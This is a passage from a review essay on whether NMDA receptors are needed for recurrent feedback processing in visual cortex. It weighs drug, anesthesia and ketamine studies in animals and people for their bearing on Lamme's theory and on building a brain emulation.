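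Recurrent processing theory is compatible with any of these arrangements, since it counts horizontal exchange as recurrent, but someone building an emulation has to pick one. Giving slow currents only to connections from higher areas, and generic currents to everything within V1, might put the slow currents in the wrong place.

### Ordinary responses that also need NMDA receptors

Long before the monkey experiment, researchers working on cats had found that NMDA antagonists reduce plain visual responses. In *Visual responses in adult cat visual cortex depend on N-methyl-D-aspartate receptors*, Miller, Chapman and Stryker (1989) infused the NMDA antagonist APV into the cortex of adult cats for a whole day. They then applied substances that activate different glutamate receptors to check which ones APV had blocked.

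In the same month, Fox, Sato and Daw (1989) reported on a much briefer treatment in *The location and function of NMDA receptors in cat and kitten visual cortex*. They applied APV for two or three minutes by iontophoresis, in which a weak electric current pushes the drug out of a fine pipette beside the neuron. In layers 2 and 3, APV substantially reduced the visual response in animals of every age.

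This partly contradicts the division between AMPA receptors for feedforward signals and NMDA receptors for feedback. But a neuron's visual response includes more than its feedforward input. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 get much of their excitation from other cortical neurons, including each other, and a response that lasts a few hundred milliseconds contains plenty of recurrent activity after the first moments. Some of the activity that APV removed in the cats was probably recurrent.

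Depolarization explains the cat results more easily than enrichment does. If NMDA receptors sit at all the excitatory synapses and pass current whenever the neuron is active, then a good visual stimulus should engage them even without feedback. But it is then unclear why Self and colleagues saw only a slight reduction from APV in monkeys. The dose, the depth of the injection or a difference between species could explain it.

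Later recordings make the species explanation less likely. Herrero and colleagues applied APV beside neurons in monkey V1 and found that it significantly lowered their firing. CNQX lowered it slightly more, but the difference between the drugs just missed statistical significance. The result shows that NMDA receptors, as well as AMPA receptors, help sustain an ordinary response in monkey V1. It doesn't show that the feedforward sweep needs NMDA receptors, because they measured firing from 200 to 500 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, long after the sweep had ended.

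Results from slices of mouse cortex are similar. *Laminar circuit organization and response modulation in mouse visual cortex* reports stimulating one layer at a time with a laser and tracking the spread of activity with a voltage-sensitive dye. Excitation flowed through the circuit mainly via AMPA receptors. Blocking NMDA receptors changed how the activity spread, by an amount that depended on the layer and the time since the stimulus.

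### Attention, which keeps its boost

When an animal attends to a stimulus, the V1 neurons that respond to it fire more. Like figure-ground modulation, this increase appears to depend on feedback from higher areas, and Herrero and colleagues expected it to need NMDA receptors as well.

Two monkeys kept their eyes on a central point while a cue showed which side to attend to. A dark bar then appeared on each side, one of them in the receptive field of the recorded neuron. The monkey had to release a touch bar when a small bright patch appeared on the cued bar, and ignore a patch on the other side. Two pipettes flanked the electrode, with openings 20 to 40 micrometers from its tip. After excluding unstable recordings, the team had 82 neurons for APV and 96 for CNQX.

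Attention still raised firing by the same proportion under either APV or CNQX. Herrero and colleagues attribute this increase to acetylcholine, another transmitter, based on their earlier experiments.

The index measures attention's effect as a proportion, dividing the difference between the firing rates with and without attention by their sum. Suppose a neuron fires 60 spikes per second with attention and 40 without, which gives an index of 20/100, or 0.2. If APV removes a quarter of every response, the rates fall to 45 and 30 and the index is 15/75, which is still 0.2, although the difference has shrunk from 20 spikes per second to 15. The index therefore can't detect a receptor that amplifies every response by the same factor. The result is evidence against a special role for NMDA receptors in attention's boost, but they may still amplify that boost along with the rest of the response.

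By blocking NMDA receptors, APV did abolish two other effects of attention. Attention normally makes a neuron's response to the same stimulus more consistent from trial to trial. It also reduces noise correlation, the tendency of neighboring neurons' responses to vary together. A higher area can't remove this shared variation by averaging over many neurons. CNQX raised noise correlation overall, but attention still reduced it. CNQX's effect on the consistency of single neurons was more like APV's, though weaker.

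APV also slowed the monkeys' reactions, which surprised the researchers given how little of the drug they had used. The slowing occurred only when the monkeys were attending to the part of the visual field affected by the drug.

A builder who checks only average firing rates would miss these effects. An emulation with generic connections might reproduce the correct boost from attention but still send a noisier signal to higher areas. Nobody has shown that this extra noise matters for experience under Lamme's theory, but it would make the signal a worse basis for organizing a scene, so the organization reading gives some reason to check for it.

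It is harder to explain why APV weakens only one of two feedback effects, attention and figure-ground modulation. *Feedforward and feedback processing for the grouping of image elements*, a lecture abstract, describes the enhanced response as a label that marks all the elements of one object, and says that attention goes to exactly the features with that label. On this account the two effects are closely related, which makes their different responses to APV surprising. The abstract claims only that feedforward and feedback processing rely "in part" on different receptors.

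Herrero and colleagues suggest that feedback for figures and feedback for attention may use different connections. They also suggest that the difference in results may come from the methods, since Self and colleagues injected the drug at one depth and recorded at many, while Herrero and colleagues placed their pipettes beside the neurons. An experiment that measured both effects in the same neurons, with the same drug and the same calculations, would resolve most of the disagreement.

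### Rhythms and suppression

Researchers can also separate feedback from feedforward signals by their rhythm. In *Alpha and gamma oscillations characterize feedback and feedforward processing*, van Kerkoerle, Self and colleagues (2014) tracked alpha and gamma waves through the layers of V1 and between visual areas. They concluded that alpha waves, at about ten cycles per second, characterize feedback, and that the faster gamma waves characterize feedforward processing.

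If that is right, blocking AMPA receptors should weaken gamma. Herrero and colleagues found that CNQX did weaken gamma and strengthened alpha, while APV strengthened gamma. The pattern fits the idea that the receptors have different roles, but rhythms are indirect evidence. Gamma depends heavily on inhibitory neurons, which also have glutamate receptors, so a drug could change the rhythm by acting on those neurons without affecting feedback.

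Higher brain areas can still influence V1 when NMDA receptors are blocked. In *Top-Down Suppression of Sensory Cortex in an NMDAR Hypofunction Model of Psychosis*, researchers gave mice MK-801, which blocks NMDA receptors throughout the brain, and recorded from layers 2 and 3 of V1. Responses to the neurons' preferred stimulus fell by 60%, compared with 31% when mice saw the stimuli repeatedly without the drug. When the researchers then silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, an area at the front of the brain, responses recovered to 37% below the starting level, so the cingulate had been suppressing V1 even with the receptors blocked.

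This is suppression, whereas figure-ground modulation involves an enhanced response, so the case doesn't directly contradict Self and colleagues. The signal may also have reached V1 indirectly, or the block may have been incomplete. But the result is still good evidence against the general claim that top-down signals need NMDA receptors. A builder would do better to ask whether the particular feedback effect that matters to the theory needs them.

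### Activity that outlasts the stimulus

Feedback usually reaches V1 while the picture is still on the screen, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the picture itself. Recurrent excitation is easier to isolate in the prefrontal cortex. While a monkey remembers where a spot of light appeared, some neurons there keep firing for seconds after the spot has gone, sustained at least partly by excitation from other neurons that are also still firing.

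Wang and colleagues found that the NMDA antagonist MK-801 sharply reduced these neurons' firing, as did a drug that blocks only receptors with GluN2B. AMPA antagonists reduced firing in 10 of 16 neurons and increased it in three. In the eight neurons tested with both kinds of drug, blocking NMDA receptors reduced firing throughout the 2.5-second memory period, whereas blocking AMPA receptors had little effect until after the first second. Wang and colleagues concluded that AMPA receptors supply a background depolarization, while NMDA receptors carry the signals that sustain the memory.

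Van Vugt, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2020), in *The Contribution of AMPA and NMDA Receptors to Persistent Firing*, repeated the comparison in a similar task and got a different answer, which weakens the earlier result's support for the idea that recurrent activity needs NMDA receptors in particular. They kept the doses low to disturb the neurons without silencing them. APV and CNQX each reduced firing when the spot appeared, during the memory period and around the eye movement. Neither drug had a reliably larger effect in one phase than in another.

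Van Vugt and colleagues think dose explains most of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used enough NMDA antagonist to nearly abolish the activity, and van Vugt and colleagues have seen a higher dose of CNQX abolish it too. Comparing two drugs by how much each reduces firing is a poor test anyway, because the result depends on how far each drug spreads and how well it binds.

So van Vugt and colleagues made a comparison that depends less on dose. Each neuron fired strongly for a preferred location and weakly for an opposite one, and they tested whether a drug's effect on the strong response predicted its effect on the weak one. The correlation was 0.87 across 41 neurons for CNQX but only 0.17 across 56 neurons for APV, because APV often reduced the strong response and barely changed the weak one. The difference remained when they compared neurons with matched firing rates, so it can't be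 explained simply by weak responses having less room to fall.

Magnesium block should produce this pattern, because magnesium already plugs most of the NMDA channels in a weakly driven neuron, leaving little for APV to block. AMPA receptors add roughly the same excitation however active the neuron is, while NMDA receptors amplify activity that is already strong. Blocking NMDA receptors made the neurons worse at distinguishing the two locations. In one monkey, a standard measure of this ability fell from 2.42 to 1.69.

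Roelfsema worked on both this study and the V1 study, and van Vugt and colleagues cite the V1 experiment as another instance of the same amplification. They also acknowledge that the two drugs affected different parts of the response in V1 but not in prefrontal cortex.

The prefrontal results favor depolarization over enrichment. If amplification of active neurons is what counts, an emulation needs more than slow synapses, because a connection that merely decays slowly would prolong activity but strengthen weak and strong responses alike. However, Wang and colleagues argue that prefrontal memory circuits are unusual, with GluN2B receptors located right at the synapse in adults, so the finding is only a hypothesis for V1.

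Wang and colleagues also found that NMDA antagonists can have opposite effects when given to the whole animal and when applied locally. Low doses of ketamine, injected into muscle, made some prefrontal neurons fire more, while NMDA antagonists applied beside such neurons never did. They suspect that the ketamine acted elsewhere in the brain and affected these neurons indirectly. Human studies, including *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, face this problem because researchers don't inject antagonists into the visual cortex of healthy volunteers.

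### Measuring the ratio at a known synapse

Researchers can test whether NMDA receptors are enriched at particular synapses without using tasks that involve figures, memory or attention. A researcher attaches a fine pipette to one neuron in a thin slice of living cortex and holds the neuron's voltage at a chosen level. Near the resting voltage, the current that follows a pulse of glutamate comes almost entirely from AMPA receptors. At a positive voltage, NMDA receptors pass current too, and only their current remains once the brief AMPA current has ended. Dividing this remaining current by the AMPA current measured near rest gives the NMDA/AMPA ratio.

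To find the ratio for feedback, the experimenter has to activate only feedback axons. Some weeks beforehand, she can put the gene for a light-sensitive channel into neurons of a higher area. Their axons in the V1 slice then release glutamate when she shines a light on them. She repeats the experiment with axons from the thalamus, or from another part of V1. If feedback synapses are enriched in NMDA receptors, the ratio should be higher for feedback. If depolarization is the whole explanation, the ratios should be about the same, because she now sets the neuron's voltage.

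The review on cortical feedback to V1 describes a mouse experiment that used light in this way for a different purpose. It compared how strongly feedback excites pyramidal cells, which are excitatory, and a major class of inhibitory cells, both in layers 2 and 3. Feedback excited both about equally, whereas feedforward input doesn't. The two pathways therefore have different effects, partly because of which cells they contact. A builder could reproduce that part of the difference with generic connections, provided that the scan recovers which cells connect to which.

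The slice experiment with the laser can't replace a measurement of the ratio, because stimulating a whole patch of a layer activates local, horizontal and long-range connections together. The drug studies can't replace one either, because they measure spikes in a working circuit, where a change at one synapse quickly leads to changes at thousands of others.

A single ratio for all feedback synapses might not be enough. The review reports that axons from V2 to V1 form differently shaped terminals in different layers of macaque cortex, and that the postsynaptic density, the dense patch of protein that holds the receptors, also differs in size. Synapses from the same source may therefore hold different numbers of receptors depending on where they end. If the ratio depends on the layer and the pathway, a builder could assign receptors by rule from the wiring alone, but if it varies between synapses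 in the same layer, she would have to measure it in the brain she is copying.

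## Weighing the evidence from anesthesia

Researchers can inject an antagonist beside a few neurons to learn which receptor those neurons rely on, but this tells them little about experience, because the monkey can still see. General anesthesia usually removes experience, so researchers can look for what changes in visual cortex when experience is lost. But an anesthetic reaches the whole brain, and most anesthetics act on several kinds of molecule, so researchers have a much harder time telling which receptor was responsible.

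### The same monkeys, awake and anesthetized

Lamme and colleagues recorded from V1 through implanted electrodes, first while the monkeys were awake and then under anesthesia. Each electrode picked up the combined spikes of several nearby neurons. The anesthetic was isoflurane, an inhaled vapor, according to *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches by V4 neurons*, a later study that includes an attempt to reconcile its results with theirs.

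Under isoflurane, the neurons kept their tuning to features inside their receptive fields, but the drug selectively suppressed figure-ground modulation. Lamme and colleagues concluded that V1 has two kinds of activity with separate mechanisms, which depend to different degrees on whether the animal is awake.

Checking an emulation by its tuning could be misleading, because a model of V1 could be tuned to the right orientations and directions of motion and still do no more than V1 does under isoflurane.

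The experiment doesn't isolate consciousness, though. An anesthetized monkey has also stopped fixating, paying attention and expecting a reward, and any of these might contribute to the modulation.

### From isoflurane to a receptor

Isoflurane doesn't necessarily remove the modulation by blocking NMDA receptors, even though Self and colleagues weakened the same modulation by blocking those receptors in V1 with APV. Before feedback can change how a V1 neuron fires, neurons in a higher area have to fire, their axons have to release glutamate, the receptors have to pass current, and the dendrite has to carry the effect to the cell body. An anesthetic could interrupt any of these steps.

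Isoflurane isn't mainly an NMDA blocker in any case. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction*, a review, groups it with drugs that strengthen GABA-A receptors. When GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, activates these receptors, they let chloride into the neuron, which makes the neuron harder to excite.

| Drug | Main action | Some other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | Blocks NMDA receptors | Blocks HCN1 channels, which help set a neuron's resting voltage |
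| Nitrous oxide, xenon | Block NMDA receptors | Open some potassium channels |
| Propofol, etomidate | Strengthen GABA-A receptors | Interfere with transmitter release |
| Isoflurane, sevoflurane | Strengthen GABA-A receptors | Reduce glutamate release |

These groups overlap. Alkire and colleagues (2008) compared the common anesthetics across eleven kinds of receptor and channel. *Modeling cortical synaptic effects of anesthesia and their cholinergic reversal* notes that desflurane, a close relative of isoflurane, also depresses NMDA receptors. So isoflurane may have had some direct effect on NMDA receptors in Lamme's monkeys.

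The anesthetic could also have reduced NMDA current without acting directly on the receptor. Stronger inhibition keeps a neuron closer to its resting voltage, where magnesium blocks the channel. Less glutamate release would also reduce the current.

The review *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) describes an imaging study of mouse visual cortex under 1.2% isoflurane, in which GABA transmission fell. Glutamate transmission onto inhibitory neurons also fell, while transmission onto pyramidal cells held up fairly well. Even the idea that isoflurane works by increasing inhibition is therefore too simple for visual cortex.

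Some of the disruption may occur before signals reach the cortex. When an experimenter moves a rat's whisker, neurons in the touch part of the thalamus normally give a sustained response. High concentrations of isoflurane cut this to a brief burst at the start. In most of these neurons, researchers could restore the sustained response with a drug that activates NMDA receptors, one that activates AMPA receptors, or one that blocks GABA-A receptors. The late part of the response therefore needed enough excitation relative to inhibition, and either type of glutamate receptor could supply that excitation. If the visual thalamus behaves the same way, V1 under isoflurane may lose some of its late activity because its input has stopped.

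### Flohr's theory of a final common pathway

Hans Flohr, the German brain researcher whom Lamme cited in 2006, argues in *The NMDA receptor and general anaesthetic action* that all general anesthetics ultimately work by inhibiting the formation of neural assemblies, which depends on NMDA synapses. An assembly is a large group of neurons that act together because the connections among them have strengthened. Flohr holds that assemblies realize the higher-order mental representations on which conscious states depend.

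Flohr's earlier *An information-processing theory of anesthesia* states the claim more precisely. It proposes that NMDA receptor activation sets the rate at which the brain generates assemblies, and that a person loses consciousness if and only if the brain's representational activity falls below a critical threshold. These representations must be self-referential, which is a stronger requirement than Lamme's. In *Sensations and brain processes*, Flohr extends the idea to brain stem lesions, which he says also inhibit the formation of assemblies, directly or indirectly.

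Ketamine fits the theory well because it blocks NMDA receptors and anesthetizes people. The other drugs fit only if they act on these receptors indirectly. Magnesium block gives Flohr a reasonable mechanism for this, since magnesium continues to block the receptors when a drug keeps neurons near rest. But such a drug also reduces almost every other kind of excitation, so its effect doesn't show that the loss of NMDA receptor activity is what anesthetizes people.

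McGill University's teaching page *Can Quantum Effects Explain Consciousness?* collects several objections to Flohr's theory. Etomidate puts people to sleep by strengthening GABA receptors, and there is no evidence that it also inhibits NMDA receptors. Critics add that if it did, it should relieve pain as ketamine does, and it doesn't. The point about pain is fairly weak, because two drugs could remove consciousness through the same step and still affect pain pathways differently. A better objection is that NMDA synapses also serve unconscious processes and help to form assemblies that have nothing to do with thought. Flohr can answer that consciousness depends on how fast assemblies form, but then he needs an independent way to measure the rate and the threshold.

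Two later findings also count against the theory. Xenon and ketamine both block NMDA receptors, but when volunteers received doses that made them equally unresponsive, those given ketamine later reported long, vivid experiences and those given xenon did not. Kordas also describes experiments in which electrical stimulation of the central thalamus restored behavioral arousal during anesthesia with propofol, sevoflurane or ketamine. If an animal can wake up with ketamine still in its brain, that much NMDA blockade isn't enough by itself to keep it unconscious. Flohr could reply that the extra excitation makes better use of the receptors that remain free. That is possible, but it would mean that the state of the rest of the circuit matters as much as the receptor.

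Flohr counts as an anesthetic any agent that inhibits the plastic changes that calcium triggers after entering through the NMDA receptor. If his theory were true, an emulation would be harder to build because it would need synapses that change while it runs. This requirement is close to the plasticity reading of Lamme.

### Signals that stop in the upper dendrite

Layer 5 pyramidal neurons suggest a different common pathway. Each has its cell body deep in the cortex and a long apical dendrite that reaches layer 1, where many feedback axons end. This feedback therefore arrives far from where the neuron generates its spikes.

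Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum of Humboldt University in Berlin tested this path in mice in 2020. They used light to depolarize the far end of the apical dendrite, according to ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*. The cell body responded with strong firing in awake mice but not in anesthetized ones. The researchers got the same result with three drugs, which *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2-Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* lists as ketamine, isoflurane and urethane.

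The light depolarized the dendrite directly, so the signal didn't need to cross a feedback synapse, and the anesthetics must have acted somewhere after that point. The signal would have been lost in the dendrite even if the receptors at the feedback synapse were working normally.

Suzuki and Larkum then found three other ways to break the connection in awake animals. They could block metabotropic glutamate receptors, block acetylcholine receptors, or silence the higher-order thalamus, the part that exchanges signals mainly with the cortex. Unlike AMPA and NMDA receptors, which also respond to glutamate, metabotropic glutamate receptors have no channel of their own and work by starting chemical reactions inside the cell. The three interventions did not include blocking AMPA or NMDA receptors.

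That doesn't rule out a role for the NMDA receptor, which can help generate electrical events in the dendrite itself, and ketamine was one of the three drugs. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* reviews four ways anesthetics might disturb the path, only one of which involves NMDA receptors on the pyramidal cell. Anesthetics could suppress the calcium spikes that travel down the main dendrite, suppress NMDA-driven potentials in its fine outer branches, excite inhibitory neurons that shut the dendrite down, or block the current through HCN channels.

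Kordas reports that when ketamine blocked HCN1 channels in cortical pyramidal cells, the dendrite and the cell body became *more* tightly coupled, the opposite of what Suzuki and Larkum saw. Ketamine may well have both effects, through different mechanisms. Mice without HCN1 in the excitatory neurons of the forebrain needed about 31% more ketamine to lose their righting reflex (the tendency to roll back onto their feet), so even this drug's anesthetic effect doesn't depend only on NMDA receptors.

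Sevoflurane seems to act at yet another point. It gradually stopped repeated firing in layer 5 neurons from mouse auditory cortex. A toxin that blocks one kind of potassium channel restored some of the currents involved, but the neurons still fired less than before.

Acetylcholine may matter for late activity in another way. In slices of rat prefrontal cortex, a drug that activates one class of acetylcholine receptor makes pyramidal cells produce plateau potentials, long depolarizations during which a cell keeps firing. *Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials in rat neocortical pyramidal cells* tested anesthetics after adding this drug, because an ordinary slice lacks the arousing chemicals of a waking brain. Propofol suppressed the plateaus, while ketamine had different effects that depended on the dose. Plateaus might let a cell sustain a response with less help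 from slow synapses, although nobody has shown that this happens during figure-ground perception.

### Directed connectivity in people

Human studies can estimate which way signals mostly flow between brain regions, but they can't follow a signal into a dendrite. Researchers usually estimate the direction by measuring how much one region's past activity helps predict what another region does next.

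Kordas reports that in 18 surgical patients, frontal cortex influenced parietal cortex more strongly during wakefulness than parietal influenced frontal. After propofol or sevoflurane, the frontal-to-parietal influence weakened and the two directions became more alike. The waking pattern returned when the patients began to respond again. A study of ketamine also found that the frontal-to-parietal influence weakened, while the parietal-to-frontal influence was fairly well preserved.

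Ketamine lowered alpha power and raised gamma power, unlike the other two drugs. Changes in rhythm can distort estimates of this kind, but the same directional effect appeared under all three drugs despite their different rhythms, which makes it less likely to be an artifact. This agreement doesn't support a special role for NMDA receptors, though, because two of the three drugs act mainly on GABA receptors.

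These are also the wrong connections for testing Lamme's theory, which places experience at stage 3, before frontal and parietal areas join the exchange. On his account, a person whose frontal feedback had failed should go on seeing if their visual areas still exchanged signals. In brain scans of volunteers under propofol, connections within the low-level visual network survived better than those in frontal and parietal networks. But the scans average activity over seconds and can't show whether the surviving link between two visual areas runs forward, backward or both ways, so they don't establish that the volunteers had experience without access.

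Animal experiments come closer to testing single pathways. In mouse cortex outside the primary sensory areas, researchers used light to activate four kinds of input separately: two from the thalamus, one from lower cortical areas and one from higher cortical areas (feedback). Isoflurane weakened the responses to feedback the most. In rats, a concentration of isoflurane that abolished the righting reflex left the auditory cortex's responses to sound intact or even stronger, but greatly reduced its responses to visual signals arriving through feedback.

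In flies, isoflurane similarly weakened the slow activity that runs from the center of the brain toward the periphery and largely spared the faster activity running inward. Anesthesia can evidently weaken feedback more than feedforward activity even in a brain that relies mainly on acetylcholine for fast excitation. But flies also have NMDA receptors, so the comparison isn't decisive.

### Vivid experience under ketamine

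An anesthetist using ketamine typically injects about 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight into a vein, and the patient stops responding within a minute or so. A quarter of that dose or less leaves people awake but dissociated, with altered perception and a sense of detachment from their bodies and surroundings. Perceptual experiments on healthy volunteers use this lower range.

Ketamine's effects at the higher, anesthetic dose complicate a simple account. Researchers gave volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine until they stopped responding, then stimulated the cortex with a magnetic pulse and recorded the electrical response. The response stayed local and simple under propofol, while under xenon it spread widely but was repetitive. Under ketamine it was about as varied as in a waking brain. Only the ketamine group later described prolonged experiences, which their brains had generated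 without much contact with their surroundings.

An anesthetic dose of an NMDA antagonist thus left experience in place. This shouldn't happen if all recurrent processing requires NMDA receptors and experience requires recurrent processing. One possible explanation is that the drug leaves enough receptors unblocked to sustain recurrent processing. Another is that the experiences under ketamine didn't depend on V1. Lamme's theory doesn't require V1 in particular, so recurrent processing among higher visual areas might be enough for dreamlike experience, even if the ability to separate a real figure from its background is lost. It would help to know whether figure-ground modulation survives in V1 at the dose that produces these reports.

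The claim that ketamine preserves experience applies to a particular range of doses and may be false at higher ones. In rats, the lowest dose that stopped the animals responding barely changed the variety of the cortical response, but twice that dose reduced it. Deeper ketamine anesthesia also brings slow waves like those seen under other drugs.

Ketamine can even strengthen recurrent activity. In the auditory cortex of gerbils, it increased responses to pure tones in layers 3 and 4, and Kordas attributes the increase to stronger and longer-lasting recurrent excitation around the input from the thalamus. This is unexpected if recurrent excitation depends on NMDA receptors, since ketamine blocks them. The usual explanation is disinhibition, the same kind of indirect effect that may have made V1 neurons fire more under ifenprodil. In mouse cortex, ketamine silenced many active neurons and activated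 others that had been quiet, so an average firing rate could hide the change altogether.

In awake mice, an unexpected sound normally makes some neurons in the primary auditory cortex respond in two waves. Ketamine, at a dose too low to anesthetize, abolished the second wave. That looks much like the loss of late activity in V1 under isoflurane, except that these mice were awake. Either a particular late response can disappear while experience in general continues, or the mice heard the sound differently. Both possibilities are compatible with Lamme's theory, but under either one, a missing late response doesn't prove that an animal is unconscious.

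Unresponsiveness does not prove that a patient has no experience, even with ordinary anesthetics. During some operations the anesthetist inflates a cuff around one forearm before giving the drug that paralyzes the muscles, so that the patient can still move that hand. In a meta-analysis of 22 studies that Kordas cites, 393 of 1,131 patients responded during induction or maintenance of anesthesia. The studies varied widely and their quality was mostly low, so the true rate could be quite different. The result still weakens the assumption behind much of this research that an anesthetized subject has no experience.

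### Contextual signals that survive

Many V1 neurons in anesthetized animals still respond differently depending on what lies outside their receptive fields, so anesthesia does not always remove the effects of feedback on V1.

An early study in anesthetized mice found that a figure evoked more activity in V1 than a background with the same pattern. Schnabel, Bossens and colleagues (2018) point out in *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse* that this modulation was strongest in layer 4 and the superficial layers and was missing from the deep layers, where awake monkeys show it strongly. They suggest that the anesthetic may have removed the deep-layer modulation. The remaining modulation could have come from the border of the figure, because mouse receptive fields are large. Even in their own experiment, which used a figure 50 degrees across, the receptive field was about half as wide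 as the figure, compared with about a quarter in monkey studies.

The study of V4 mentioned earlier found weak figure-ground modulation, beginning after about 79 milliseconds, in monkeys that had received fentanyl. This isn't much of an exception, because the researchers gave the fentanyl to relieve pain and say it doesn't cause loss of consciousness. They also recorded from a higher area than Lamme did, and feedback from V4 to V1 might fail while V4 still distinguishes figure from ground.

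A much harder case comes from Zhu and colleagues (2024), who recorded from V1 neurons in two anesthetized macaques to study border ownership, in which a neuron whose receptive field lies on an object's edge fires more when the object is on one particular side. The image inside the receptive field, and for some distance around it, is the same whichever side the object is on. Of 621 neurons, 133 (about 21%) showed the effect, which is similar to earlier results from awake monkeys.

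The animals were breathing isoflurane in a mixture of nitrous oxide and oxygen, after an initial dose of ketamine. Border ownership therefore persisted under isoflurane, which suppressed figure-ground modulation in Lamme's monkeys, combined with nitrous oxide, which blocks NMDA receptors. Half an atmosphere of nitrous oxide blocks only some of these receptors, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test the same neurons in awake animals, so the effect may have been weaker than usual. But they make a good case that border ownership depends on feedback. It appears about 10 to 35 milliseconds after a neuron's first response, too soon for slow horizontal fibers to carry signals from the far side of a large object.

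Figure-ground modulation in the middle of a figure starts later, about 55 milliseconds after the first response. This delay may explain why it doesn't survive isoflurane when the earlier effect does. A quick exchange between neighboring areas could still work under isoflurane even if a slower process that has to build up over several exchanges fails.

*Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex of Anesthetized and Awake Macaques* fits this pattern. Experimenters show a picture to one eye and then flash a different picture to the other, which makes the first one vanish. The resulting changes in V1 were small and about the same in anesthetized monkeys as in awake ones that only fixated. The researchers attribute these changes to circuits within the early visual areas.

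Border ownership is a problem for the organization reading, since assigning an edge to an object is part of organizing a scene. If Zhu's monkeys had no experience, some organizing feedback can occur without it, and the reading must require something more for experience. A builder who applies the removal criterion should therefore preserve the later enhancement across the whole figure, because an emulation that showed only border ownership would match an anesthetized monkey.

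### Do different anesthetics converge?

Kordas reviewed 119 articles published up to mid-2026 and found considerable agreement that feedback is vulnerable to anesthetics, but no single state that all the drugs produce. One person chose the articles and didn't grade their quality, so the review is a better guide to what researchers have found than to how strong the evidence is.

The best evidence for convergence in a particular type of cell comes from mice. In *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) found that different anesthetics all made layer 5 pyramidal neurons fire in step across large distances, and that no other type of cortical neuron synchronized this way consistently. Suzuki and Larkum found the dendrites uncoupled in these same cells. A neuron that no longer responds to feedback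 may fall into a shared rhythm more easily, though this connection is a guess.

Another group recorded from the cortex under propofol, ketamine and dexmedetomidine, a sedative that acts on receptors for noradrenaline. With all three, activity took longer to settle after a sensory stimulus, which the researchers interpret as a loss of stability. Kordas also cites work in which increasing ketamine made cortical activity more stable. The first effect was clearest at low frequencies and the second at high ones, so they may not contradict each other. Still, it is difficult to draw conclusions from a shared mechanism that depends this much on the choice of frequency.

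Other comparisons found differences between the drugs. When researchers matched isoflurane, propofol and ketamine for depth of sedation in mice, all three reduced average activity, but ketamine excited a larger minority of excitatory neurons and activated some inhibitory cells that the others didn't. In a randomized study of 160 healthy men given propofol, dexmedetomidine, sevoflurane or the S form of ketamine, low glucose use in the thalamus distinguished those who had lost contact with their surroundings from those who hadn't under every drug except ketamine. *Common functional mechanisms underlying dynamic brain network changes across five general anesthetics*, a brain-scanning study in rats, still describes the mechanism that all the drugs share as unclear.

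### Receptors in an emulation of an awake brain

If the drugs do all weaken feedback, anesthesia is less useful for choosing which receptors to emulate, because a researcher can't infer from the failed feedback which molecule caused it. Ketamine could have blocked the NMDA receptors, propofol could have strengthened the inhibition, and either could have silenced the dendrite.

The evidence from anesthesia does show that modeling NMDA receptors might not be sufficient. Even if every feedback synapse in an emulation had the correct slow current and voltage dependence, the signal could still fade before it reached the cell body. An emulation that models the apical dendrite also has to include whatever keeps the dendrite connected to the cell body in an awake animal, which seems to include acetylcholine, metabotropic glutamate receptors and input from the thalamus.

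A simpler model may avoid this problem. In many network models, neurons have no dendrites and feedback acts on the same voltage as every other input, so the neurons can't become uncoupled. This in effect fixes them in the awake state, which may be enough if the emulation never needs to sleep. Acetylcholine could then be a constant, or one slowly changing number for a whole area, without a separate receptor at each synapse.

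She can't determine from the anesthesia experiments whether she may leave out the NMDA receptor as well. None of them removed it from a brain and then retuned everything else, as the removal criterion requires. The rescue experiment in the rat thalamus suggests a more informative test in V1. Researchers could apply a small amount of an NMDA activator beside the recorded neurons in a monkey under light isoflurane and see whether figure-ground modulation returns. They could then try an AMPA activator at a dose that raises firing by the same amount. If only the NMDA activator restored the modulation, that would be good evidence that the receptor contributes something besides excitation. If both did, stronger generic connections might be enough, and if neither did, the missing step probably lies in the dendrite or in the higher areas that send the feedback.

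## Weighing the drug studies in people

People given NMDA antagonists at doses too low to anesthetize can still say what they see, so researchers can test whether the drugs change what people report seeing, which the monkey experiments could not do. Monkeys given APV in one small patch of V1 still found the figure, which was easy to see. A pill or infusion reaches the whole brain, so it is more likely to change perception, but its effects are harder to attribute to feedback in visual cortex.

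Three studies from the University of Amsterdam are the most directly relevant. Two used ketamine and found impairments. The third used memantine, a milder NMDA antagonist prescribed for Alzheimer's disease, and the drug strengthened the signal the researchers had expected it to weaken.

### A texture task under ketamine

In *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception*, Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues (2013) showed volunteers a grid of 17 by 17 short horizontal lines. Three lines in the upper left or upper right were diagonal, and the volunteers had to say whether these formed a row or a column. They also had to identify a letter at the center, which kept their eyes there. A mask covered the display after an interval that shrank from 467 to 66 milliseconds over the session.

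Each participant received ketamine in one session and a saline placebo in another, two weeks apart. The dose was small, at 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight followed by 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per hour. In the 16 people whose data the researchers could use, ketamine impaired performance on both the texture task (*p* = 0.002) and the letter task (*p* = 0.004). The letter task requires much less grouping of separate elements, so some of the impairment was general. But the impairment was larger on the texture task (*p* = 0.01), where it occurred whether or not participants got the letter right.

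That extra loss is the evidence that ketamine affects feature integration, but blurred vision could explain part of it. Two-thirds of the participants reported reduced acuity under ketamine, which might make it harder to see small lines off to one side without affecting a letter they were looking straight at as much. Meuwese and colleagues recommend a control task of matched difficulty.

They argue that the drug did not simply make everything harder, because it impaired the texture task by about the same amount at every mask interval. But this result fits slightly awkwardly with their own explanation. If ketamine weakens or delays recurrent processing, an early mask should make the impairment worse, and nearly half a second without a mask should let people recover some of what they lost. With 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed either effect.

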